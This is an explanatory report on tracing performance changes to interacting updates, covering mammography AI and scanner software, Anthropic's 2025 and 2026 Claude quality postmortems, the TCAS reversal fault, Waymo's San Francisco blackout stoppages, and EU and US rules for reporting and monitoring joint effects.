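**Comparing sites.** Suppose the recall rate rises from 11% to 30% at hospitals that installed an update and from 11% to 13% at those that didn't. A cause that all the hospitals share, such as a new screening policy, can explain only about two points of the 19-point rise at the updated hospitals. The comparison can't separate the update from anything else that happened only at those hospitals, such as an adjustment the engineer made on the same visit. The comparison can't be made if every hospital installs the update at once.

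**Replaying inputs.** As with reference inputs, the provider runs stored inputs from before the change through today's system and compares the results with those recorded at the time. If they match, the provider next looks for the cause in the devices and the patients. If they differ, the cause lies after the point where the stored inputs enter. To replay an agent's task, the provider also needs the answers the agent's tools gave at the time. It must run the task several times because a language model's answers vary. A fault that occurs only under heavy load may not appear in a replay.

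**Swapping components** gives the strongest evidence, because the investigator decides what changes. If the X-ray manufacturer supplies the same exposures processed with its old and new software, and the program scores the two sets differently, the software caused the difference. But this shows only that the software *can* cause such a change. To conclude that it explains the whole change at the hospitals, the provider also needs to show that the difference in the test is as large as the change at the hospitals. Ideally, the change should also disappear when a hospital goes back to the old software.

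A single swap also cannot show whether the effect depends on which AI version is running. For that, the provider needs four tests.

### Measuring an interaction with four tests

In this invented example, a provider tests two versions of its screening program on images from old and new device software and records how many women are recalled with each combination.

| | Old device software | New device software | Change |
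|---|---|---|---|
| AI version A | 11% | 30% | +19 points |
| AI version B | 12% | 13% | +1 point |

As in the earlier pneumonia example, the interaction is the difference between the two changes:

(30 − 11) − (13 − 12) = 18 percentage points.

Starting the calculation from the AI versions gives the same result. Using A instead of B adds 17 points on the new device software and subtracts one on the old, a difference of 18. The figure therefore measures the effect of the combination and does not show which product is at fault.

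Now suppose a hospital installs the device update and AI version B on the same night. Its recall rate goes from 11% to 13%, and nobody sees a reason to investigate. But if another hospital installs the device update and keeps version A, or the first hospital goes back to version A because of an unrelated fault in B, that hospital would recall 30% of women. Installing the device update a few weeks before version B would have revealed the problem. Installing version B first would not, because the hospital would never have run the device update with version A, so the provider still has to test that combination separately.

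With 1,000 different women in each of the four groups, chance can move the 18-point estimate by about 4.5 points either way. Detecting a three-point interaction would take about 3,900 women in each group. The provider needs far fewer if it runs the same exposures through all four combinations, because differences between the women then largely cancel out.

The answer can also depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If an update moves one version from 10% to 20% and another from 20% to 40%, it adds 10 points to the first and 20 to the second, but doubles both. Percentage points are usually better when the concern is workload, because each point represents the same number of extra women.

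A real update has produced a similar pattern. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a retrospective study of breast-cancer diagnosis at several centres, found that only some models performed well on images from updated software.

### The Scottish upgrades as a natural experiment

Staggered updates can take the place of a planned test. The analysis code published with *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* gives estimated upgrade dates for the X-ray units. Unit 4 moved to the new scanner software in September 2016, and Units 1, 2 and 3 followed in February, March and May 2019. Unit 5 kept the old version throughout.

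For about 29 months, only one unit ran the new software. A cause that affected the whole region, such as a change in which women the service invited, should have raised the AI program's recall rate on all five units in 2016. The program's recall rate later jumped on the other upgraded units too, so coincidence is a poor explanation. As a second comparison, the human readers' recall rate hardly changed on the same images.

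The upgrade dates were not assigned at random, so other changes around the same time could still be the cause. An engineer who installed the software may have adjusted or replaced something else on the same visit, or a unit may have begun to serve a different district. Even a perfect experiment comparing whole versions could not show which of the enhancements in version 1.8 mattered.

The evidence is also unevenly spread across the four upgraded units. The main evaluation covered April 2016 to March 2019, so it included only five months of data from Unit 4 before its upgrade and none from Unit 3 after its upgrade. Most of the post-upgrade screens in that evaluation must have come from Unit 4. Processing the same exposures with both versions would remove most of these doubts.

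### Attributing a change to particular shifts in the data

Sometimes several things change together and nobody can reverse them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to divide the resulting loss of performance among the changes. The method treats each shift in the data as a player in a game and uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a result fairly among the players who produced it.

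Suppose a hospital's patients are now older, its scanner images have changed, and a program that used to make 80 errors per 1,000 patients now makes 140. The table, which uses invented figures, also shows what the error rate would have been if only one of those two changes had happened.

| What has changed | Errors per 1,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 0 |
| Patients' ages only | 90 | 10 |
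| Scanner images only | 110 | 30 |
| Both | 140 | 60 |

If the ages changed first, they would add 10 errors and the images would then add 50. If the images changed first, each would add 30. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

- ages: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 errors;
- images: (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 errors.

The provider has observed only the first and last rows and must estimate the other two. To estimate the effect of age alone, it gives more weight to the old records of elderly patients until the age mix matches that of the new records, then recalculates the error rate. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones.

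Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age had shifted. The error in the model's predicted probabilities rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of that increase to age. When they added more older patients and retrained the model, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on all the data or on the Southern patients alone.

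The method needs confirmed outcomes from after the change, which may take years to arrive. It also needs a correct diagram of which variables influence which. The new data must also overlap with the old, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet for device updates. If new software makes every image sharper than any earlier one, there are no old images to give more weight to, and the provider can't estimate the "scanner images only" row.

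Shapley values also hide interactions. In the example, the two shifts add 10 and 30 errors separately but 60 together, and the method splits the extra 20 equally between them. A provider has to look at all four rows to see the interaction.

Later work has addressed some of these problems:

- Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, extended the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. For a new imaging centre, they attributed a 6.5% loss to the images and 2.6% to differences in how experts had marked the lesions. The data came from only 53 patients, and the spreads around these figures (9.1% and 5.8%) are larger than the figures themselves.
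- Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, avoid the need for a causal diagram. Their method first tests whether any sizeable group of patients has suffered a large loss, then looks for variables that could explain it. It keeps a variable as a suspect unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave many suspects.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) shows what can happen when an investigator assumes the wrong kind of cause. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, or because a failed link between two data tables has replaced their activity with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using new data on who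 left.

| Assumption behind the estimate | Average error when people listened less | Average error when the link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The customers have changed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The recording has changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |

In both cases, making the wrong assumption gave worse results than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as whether each link succeeded, to reproduce a known fault on old data with confirmed outcomes. They can then estimate how much performance a repair would recover if nothing else changed. This helps a provider decide which fault to repair first, though the main experiments assume someone has already identified the fault.

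### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Faults are much harder to separate when they overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude language models degraded the models' answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Start | What happened | Extent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
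| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | Three models, for between four and nine days | Rollback on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25–26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token | Confirmed on Haiku 3.5, suspected on two other models | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change to how the company balanced traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. Engineers did not immediately link the complaints to the change. If they had relied on dates alone, they might have blamed the traffic change and reversed it. That would have reduced the harm but left the routing fault of 5 August in place.

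The routing fault also affected some users much more than others, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Other users saw nothing wrong, so the reports seemed to conflict.

The company's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, and the model then misses half of those it would have answered correctly, the score falls by about 0.3 points, while chance alone can move it by 2.5 points. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, making the failures harder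 to find and reproduce.

Differences in symptoms, models and platforms helped engineers tell the faults apart. For example, foreign characters in an English answer pointed to corrupted output, while misrouting also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon and Google. To investigate the compiler bug, engineers wrote a short piece of code and changed one component, the processor it ran on. The code gave wrong results on the company's specialised chips and correct ones on ordinary processors.

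The compiler bug was itself an interaction effect. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed that workaround in the August code because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. Its appearance could also depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so a replay that ran correctly would have been weak evidence that the bug was absent.

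Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there anyway. This was sensible, since a correction that is easy to make and reverse needs less proof. The account is Anthropic's own and includes no measure of how much worse the affected answers were.

### A similar case in 2026

The following spring, Claude Code users again reported worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these reports to three changes in the product around the model:

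- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced coding quality. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

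The service through which developers send requests directly to the model was unaffected. That comparison pointed to the surrounding product.

Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different versions from those the public used.

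The instruction on length had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the problem by running a broader set of evaluations and removing lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this figure, and with enough evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time can miss such combinations, for the same reason that a single swap can.

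Customers' own records can help too. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. The symptoms she reported broadly match the company's account, though it does not confirm all of her claims.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
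| Suspend use | Serious harm is possible and the cause is unknown | Staff must do without the system |
| Roll back | Someone can reverse a recent change | Old faults return |
| Pin a version | A component works now but an update is due | Security fixes may have to wait |
| Recalibrate the threshold | Scores have moved but the ranking is intact | It cannot repair a worse ranking |
| Retrain | The ranking has deteriorated | It takes time and confirmed outcomes |
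| Block a configuration | One combination fails and others work | Some sites lose the system |

A provider can combine these. After the Scottish upgrade, the provider could have blocked version 1.8 for a few weeks while it worked out a new threshold, and kept the program running on the other units.

Recalibration is quick and improves the recall rate at once, but it can also make the AI program miss more cancers. With its original threshold, the program found 298 of the 303 cancers in the Scottish test data and recalled 21,929 women. With thresholds set for each software version, it found 277 and recalled 5,896. This avoided about 16,000 false alarms but missed 21 more cancers. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a medical judgement, but the researchers could measure both effects because they had the women's outcomes.

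A live service usually doesn't have the outcomes yet. Suppose 80 of every 10,000 women have cancer, and an upgrade both raises the program's scores and makes its ranking worse:

| | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 1,100 | 73 |
| After it, old threshold | 3,000 | 74 |
| After it, new threshold | 1,100 | 66 |

When the program was recalling 3,000 women, the extra recalls made up for its poorer ranking. The new threshold returns the recall rate to 11%, but the program now finds seven fewer cancers than before the upgrade. A service the size of the Scottish one would need about a year and a half of new screens to have a good chance of noticing this loss. The provider should therefore check a new threshold on images of known cancers from the new configuration before accepting it.

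Such images are scarce. In Scotland, the threshold for version 1.8 was set using 6,341 screens, including 97 with cancer. At the normal rate, the service would need nearly eight months to find that many cancers.

The automatic method that Roschewitz and colleagues tested in 2023 doesn't need outcome data. It compares the spread of recent scores with the spread on older images, then stretches or squeezes the new scores until the two match. It gave good results with as few as 250 cases. However, it assumes that the share of people with the disease has stayed roughly the same. If cancer became more common and scores rose as a result, the method would wrongly lower them. The researchers suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that a person can look for other causes.

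Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a correction designed for a change in disease rates can do serious damage if the images have changed instead. Their procedure estimates the new disease rate from the program's outputs and selects older images with the same rate. If these still look different from the new images, the images themselves have changed, because of either the equipment or the mix of patients. With 250 mammography examinations, checking the program's outputs alone detected 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the methods that compared the images detected at least 80%.

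### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death, serious harm to health and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also has a final deadline, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident:

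- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The first report may be incomplete. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Most reports are made under the medical device rules, which have similar deadlines. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says that draft EU guidance will explain how to assess causality and when a provider counts as aware of an incident. The page gives the same starting dates for the reporting duty as for the other high-risk rules.

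A provider that waits until it has run all four tests of an interaction could easily miss these deadlines. "Reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than proof. The definition also includes indirect harm, so a provider takes a risk if it stays silent on the grounds that the scanner may be to blame.

Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes before it has informed the authority. Rolling back a version could have that effect, so the provider should first save the versions, settings and logs, and then inform the authority. In the meantime, the hospital can stop using the system without altering it.

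### When a correction needs a new assessment

A correction can require a new conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, a system needs one after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Retraining could well count as a substantial modification, and so could a new threshold that changes the accuracy the provider has declared. Returning to a version that has already passed its assessment is less likely to count. A provider can avoid much of the uncertainty by describing likely corrections in its original assessment, including how it will recalibrate for new device software. A hospital should be careful about changing a threshold without the provider's agreement, because a deployer that makes a substantial modification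 takes on the provider's duties.

The exemption for older systems ends if their design changes significantly, so a provider may prefer to adjust a threshold slightly rather than retrain a system that needs it.

In the United States, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For a screening program, the plan could require recalibration on a set number of cancers after each new version of the scanner software, and require the provider to block the configuration if sensitivity stays below 88%. Roschewitz and colleagues note that regulators have to agree to such plans and that the plans should include human oversight. They don't claim that automatic recalibration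 would replace ordinary audits.

### Who is responsible when every component works as specified

After the Scottish upgrade, each company could reasonably have said that its own product worked. Calculating the size of the interaction does not show which product is at fault, because in the four-test example the result is 18 points whichever product the calculation starts with.

The AI Act places most of the burden on the AI provider. If a high-risk system no longer complies, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even if another company's update caused the problem. The hospital still has its own duty to suspend a risky system. The provider must also have written agreements with companies that supply components for a high-risk system that set out the information and technical access it needs. It is doubtful whether this requirement covers the maker of a separate X-ray machine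 that the hospital bought.

For compensation claims, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Meeting an internal specification is therefore not a complete defence for an AI provider that ignored scanner updates, or for a scanner manufacturer that knew AI programs would read its images. If both are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

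A contract can divide the practical work more clearly than these laws do, and it should assign tasks according to what each party controls. The hospital knows when it will install an update, the device maker can supply test images, and the AI provider can test its program and set the threshold. The contract should also say who leads an investigation and who pays for extra readings while it continues. The hospital should be able to suspend the system on its own, because it can do so within minutes, without waiting for the companies to agree on a cause.

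## Finding effects that no single provider can see

A contract between a hospital and its suppliers helps once somebody has noticed a problem. But even a diligent provider can miss problems where every system stays within its own limits and the harm comes from what the systems do together.

In a hypothetical case, 140 hospitals buy gloves from one supplier. Each uses an ordering agent from one of seven competing companies, which serve 20 hospitals each. A hospital normally orders two weeks' supply every two weeks, so the supplier receives about 10 orders a day and keeps enough stock to fill 60. Then a news report predicts a shortage, and every agent orders on the same day. If only one company's agents had reacted, the supplier would have received about 29 orders that day and filled them all. Instead it receives 140, and 80 hospitals get nothing, including some that have almost run out.

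Each company could examine its own records and find 20 orders of normal size, placed about a week early for a sensible reason. Seeing the whole problem requires comparing all seven sets of records, which competitors have little reason to share. The supplier sees the total but may not know that agents placed the orders.

### How aviation found a fault in collision-avoidance systems

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have it, the two units exchange radio messages so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. If a pilot does the opposite, the units may need to reverse their instructions. Version 7.0, introduced in Europe in 2000, allowed this too rarely. Each unit kept its instruction as long as the manoeuvre would work if its own pilot obeyed, even when the pilot was visibly disobeying. The units also could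 not reverse their instructions while the aircraft were climbing or descending at nearly the same height.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet over Überlingen in Germany. A controller told the crew of one, a Tupolev 154, to descend. TCAS then told them to climb, but they followed the controller. In the other aircraft, a Boeing 757, TCAS told the crew to descend, and they obeyed. Both aircraft descended, neither TCAS unit reversed its instruction, and the aircraft collided.

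EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, had predicted this fault in early 2000, just after setting up a project to look for weaknesses in version 7.0. EUROCONTROL reports that the project identified twelve potential issues. According to its *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), analysis and simulations revealed the reversal problem, and monitoring from 2001 to 2005 then found it in real flights. Analysts used recorded flight data, radar, and reports from pilots and controllers. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, count twelve known events, eight of them in Europe. Monitoring programmes discovered most of these, and every programme that looked for the fault found it.

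The estimate of how often it happened rested on very little data. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) names British Airways as the partner in collecting it. The airline had two events in 14 months, during which it flew 30,190 hours a month:

2 / (14 × 30,190) ≈ 4.7 events per million flight hours.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 17. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, the best estimate is about 59 events a year, and the low end of the interval gives seven. Zeitlin and colleagues put the chance that an event ends in a collision at 0.0046, so the risk was

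4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 4.6 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour,

or one collision in Europe about every four years. That is more than 20 times the rate of one in a billion hours that aviation tolerates for catastrophic equipment hazards. Yet an airline flying 50,000 hours a year would meet the fault only about once in four years, and might well put it down to a pilot who ignored an instruction.

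In 2009 EUROCONTROL searched British and French recordings covering 3.4 million flight hours and found two more events. That is about 0.6 per million hours, an eighth of the earlier rate and just inside that rate's confidence interval. The earlier rate may have been too high, or crews may have followed TCAS more often after Überlingen. The combined risk from this fault and a second one, in which pilots misunderstood a spoken instruction, was still about ten times the tolerable rate.

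Version 7.1 corrected both faults. A unit now checks whether its own aircraft is moving the wrong way and, if so, stops assuming that the pilot will comply. Five independent evaluations tested this change, including simulations by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, with 1,086,000 encounters in each run. Because airlines would not all upgrade at once, MITRE also tested old units paired with new ones. When one pilot ignored TCAS, these mixed pairs did slightly better than two old units.

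The correction took much longer than the discovery. Standards bodies approved version 7.1 in June and September 2008, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an online summary of the change. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), an overview for pilots, says new aircraft needed it from 1 March 2012. The overview also lists a slower timetable, with deadlines of 1 January 2014 for new installations and 1 January 2017 for existing units. These deadlines fell between 12 and 17 years after the first prediction.

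Several conditions made the discovery possible. All units followed one specification, so an event at one airline was evidence about every aircraft with version 7.0. EUROCONTROL had no product to sell, and airlines let it see their records. TCAS also transmits its instructions by radio, so ground stations can record them without asking the airline. Everyone agreed that a near miss meant two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

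AI markets lack most of these conditions. Competing agents run on different models, and there is no agreed definition of a near miss between two agents. TCAS follows fixed rules, so analysts could replay an encounter and get the same instructions, whereas a language model's answers vary. No airline gains from a collision, but sellers may gain when their pricing agents push prices up together, and they would then have little reason to hand over the records.

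### Many copies of one system in the San Francisco power cut

Joint effects can also come from many copies of one product. The robotaxi company Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in confirmation requests delayed the replies and added to the congestion.

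Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all of these were at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

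KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country. Hypothetical rates show how a cautious rule can overload these workers. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and all 70 workers are free. If each car needs a worker 1% of the time, eight workers are busy on average, and there is practically no chance that all 70 will be busy at once. If a power cut raises that figure to 10%, the cars need 80 workers on average and the queue keeps growing. A test of a single car would show only that it needed help for six minutes in an hour.

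Waymo could have tested for this on its own, because it controlled both the cars and the remote assistance. It was less able to see how the stopped cars affected the city. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that deals with each car separately may be unable to work out that order.

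Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that state regulators were looking into the incident. The most detailed figures come from the company and the city, and public bodies have not always used them correctly. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

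Waymo has given its cars more information about power cuts. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests surge. These changes are sensible, but marking a region by mistake would change the behaviour of every car in it at once. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for such emergencies. That July, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported gridlock involving Waymo cars during Independence Day celebrations. This was a different situation, so it doesn't show that the changes for power cuts failed.

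### Five ways to monitor joint effects

| Method | Who could run it | What they would need to see | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | A regulator or industry body | Time, place, versions and other systems involved | Partly, within some sectors |
| Pooled records | A body with no product to sell | The same measures from every provider | In aviation, and for robotaxi stops in California |
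| Agent identifiers | Providers, with an independent register | Which agent took each action and who is responsible for it | Optional in EU guidance |
| Joint simulation | A test laboratory, or whoever runs the shared service | Working copies of every system | In aviation, but apparently not as a routine among AI competitors |
| Halting limits | Whoever runs the shared service, or a regulator | A live total | On stock exchanges |

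**Shared incident reports** can help organisations learn from each other's failures. San Francisco had a warning six months before the power cut. On 8 June 2025 its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Other robotaxi operators could have used a report of this to test their own hotlines. But somebody has to recognise an incident before reporting it, and in the glove example none of the seven companies would have filed a report.

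**Pooled records** would have revealed that case, and one number per company per day would have been enough. Agreeing on what to count is the hard part. The CPUC has done this for robotaxis by defining a stoppage as at least 120 seconds during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Operators report stoppages to the commission only once a quarter, and San Francisco cannot see the details because Waymo claims they are confidential. The usefulness of pooled records also depends on what people look for in them. EUROCONTROL's analysts found the reversal fault because they had predicted it and knew what to search for.

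**Agent identifiers** would be codes attached to each message or order, showing which agent sent it, the agent's version and who is responsible for the agent. Aircraft already have such codes, which TCAS uses to decide which aircraft has priority when both units choose the same direction. With identifiers, the glove supplier could have counted the orders from each company's agents and warned all seven. The codes would need digital signatures to prevent forgery. A supplier could refuse orders from agents without a code, but an agent that fills in an ordinary web form can pass for a person.

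*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the EU's AI Act applies to agents. It reports that the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models lists identification methods, communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools as possible safeguards but does not require any of them.

**Joint simulation** before a large update would let providers see how their agents behave together without exposing the public to the result. A laboratory could run each company's agent through a sealed interface, so competitors never see the code. The simulation needs realistic assumptions about people. In MITRE's simulations, when both pilots followed TCAS's instructions, it reduced near-collisions to 2.3% of the number without it, whichever version the aircraft carried. Version 7.1 showed a benefit only when one pilot ignored TCAS, lowering the figure from 9.7% to 8.1%.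 Analysts knew to include such pilots because recordings around Boston had shown that most crews failed to respond promptly and correctly. AI providers would need similar records of how staff react to their systems.

**Halting limits** stop activity when a joint total moves too far. US stock exchanges, for example, usually pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. The glove supplier could hold automatic orders after the fortieth in a day and let hospital staff confirm the urgent ones. This limit would catch the joint surge but allow one company's surge of 29 orders. Halting limits are probably the easiest of the five to introduce, because the supplier needs no access to any agent.

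Stopping is not always safe. In San Francisco the stopped cars were the problem, and most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly note that going back to an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, which an agent may not have after an irreversible action. Whoever sets a limit should therefore decide beforehand what each system does when the limit is reached.

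Regulators can already halt a single company. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Such an order requires officials to reach a decision about one operator, whereas a joint limit would have to cover several operators and take effect within minutes.

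### Cost, secrecy, competition law and blame

Joint monitoring costs money and usually finds nothing. The monitoring body can avoid much of the expense by using records that already exist, as EUROCONTROL did with radar and flight data. San Francisco's agencies propose that duties grow with the size of a robotaxi fleet. On that principle, a company whose agents serve 20 hospitals might have to send only one daily count.

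Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. Waymo at first refused to give the CPUC its number of stops, calling it a trade secret. The Voice of San Francisco, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that a judge reprimanded the company for this. Waymo published the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold similar data in future. It therefore seems unlikely that a single total was a valuable secret. Detailed times and places could reveal where a company finds its customers, so a monitoring body might keep those private and publish totals.

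Competition law is a more serious obstacle. Competitors who exchange current prices or order volumes can use them to avoid competing, and under EU law the exchange itself can be an infringement. A neutral body reduces this risk if it collects each provider's figures separately and publishes only old totals, but old totals are useless for a quick warning. The body could instead monitor live figures and send out only an alarm. With only two providers, even a published total is too revealing, because each can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

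Joint data can also lead people to blame the wrong system. San Francisco's emergency line received 3,978 calls on the day of the power cut, about 43% more than average. Incidents with driverless cars rose from six on the previous Saturday to 42, whereas an increase in line with calls would have meant about nine. This suggests that the cars had a real effect, but jammed traffic may have trapped some of them, as it trapped other vehicles. The city accepts that precise attribution is difficult and says that preparing for the next emergency matters more. A joint alarm is best treated as a reason to investigate, because companies would have a strong incentive to report less if it led straight to a penalty.

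### Periodic reports and continuing visibility

Under the AI Act, authorities learn about a high-risk system mainly when the provider registers it, when someone reports a serious incident or raises an alert, and when an authority investigates. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or to intervene when necessary. The San Francisco case supports their argument, because the service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged. A quarterly report might arrive months later, and even the Act's shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days.

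The reports may also be hard to combine. Linking a serious incident to one provider's system is difficult when several companies' agents and tools contributed and each company holds part of the record. Providers of AI systems must investigate such incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty to report what the investigation concluded. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which generally supervise high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and systems that a company builds on its own model. Different authorities could therefore supervise two agents involved in the same incident. The glove-ordering agents would probably not count as high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply to them.

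Regulators have the most influence over a company while it is waiting for permission. San Francisco's agencies say that companies cooperate best when a permit decision is pending. A letter from CPUC (2026) fits that pattern. While Waymo had a request before the commission, staff asked for more information, and in May 2026 the company supplied its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions. Regulators lose much of this influence once they grant permission, although the system and its surroundings continue to change.

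The authority could maintain visibility if providers automatically sent it a few totals, such as orders per hour or cars waiting for help. It could demand detailed records when a total moved beyond an agreed limit. This would be more realistic than having officials read everything that agents do, which would threaten users' privacy. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have the expertise or money even for their present tasks. The authority would also need to reach someone at the company quickly. A California law requires robotaxi operators, from July 2026, to run a hotline on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds.

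Research has not settled which totals an authority should watch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unsolved problems at each stage of managing the risks of advanced AI, but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep the scope manageable. For robotaxis, the stoppage count is a reasonable first measure. For agents that trade, order goods or book appointments, the companies that receive their requests may be better placed than any regulator to choose the first measures, because they already see the combined demand.
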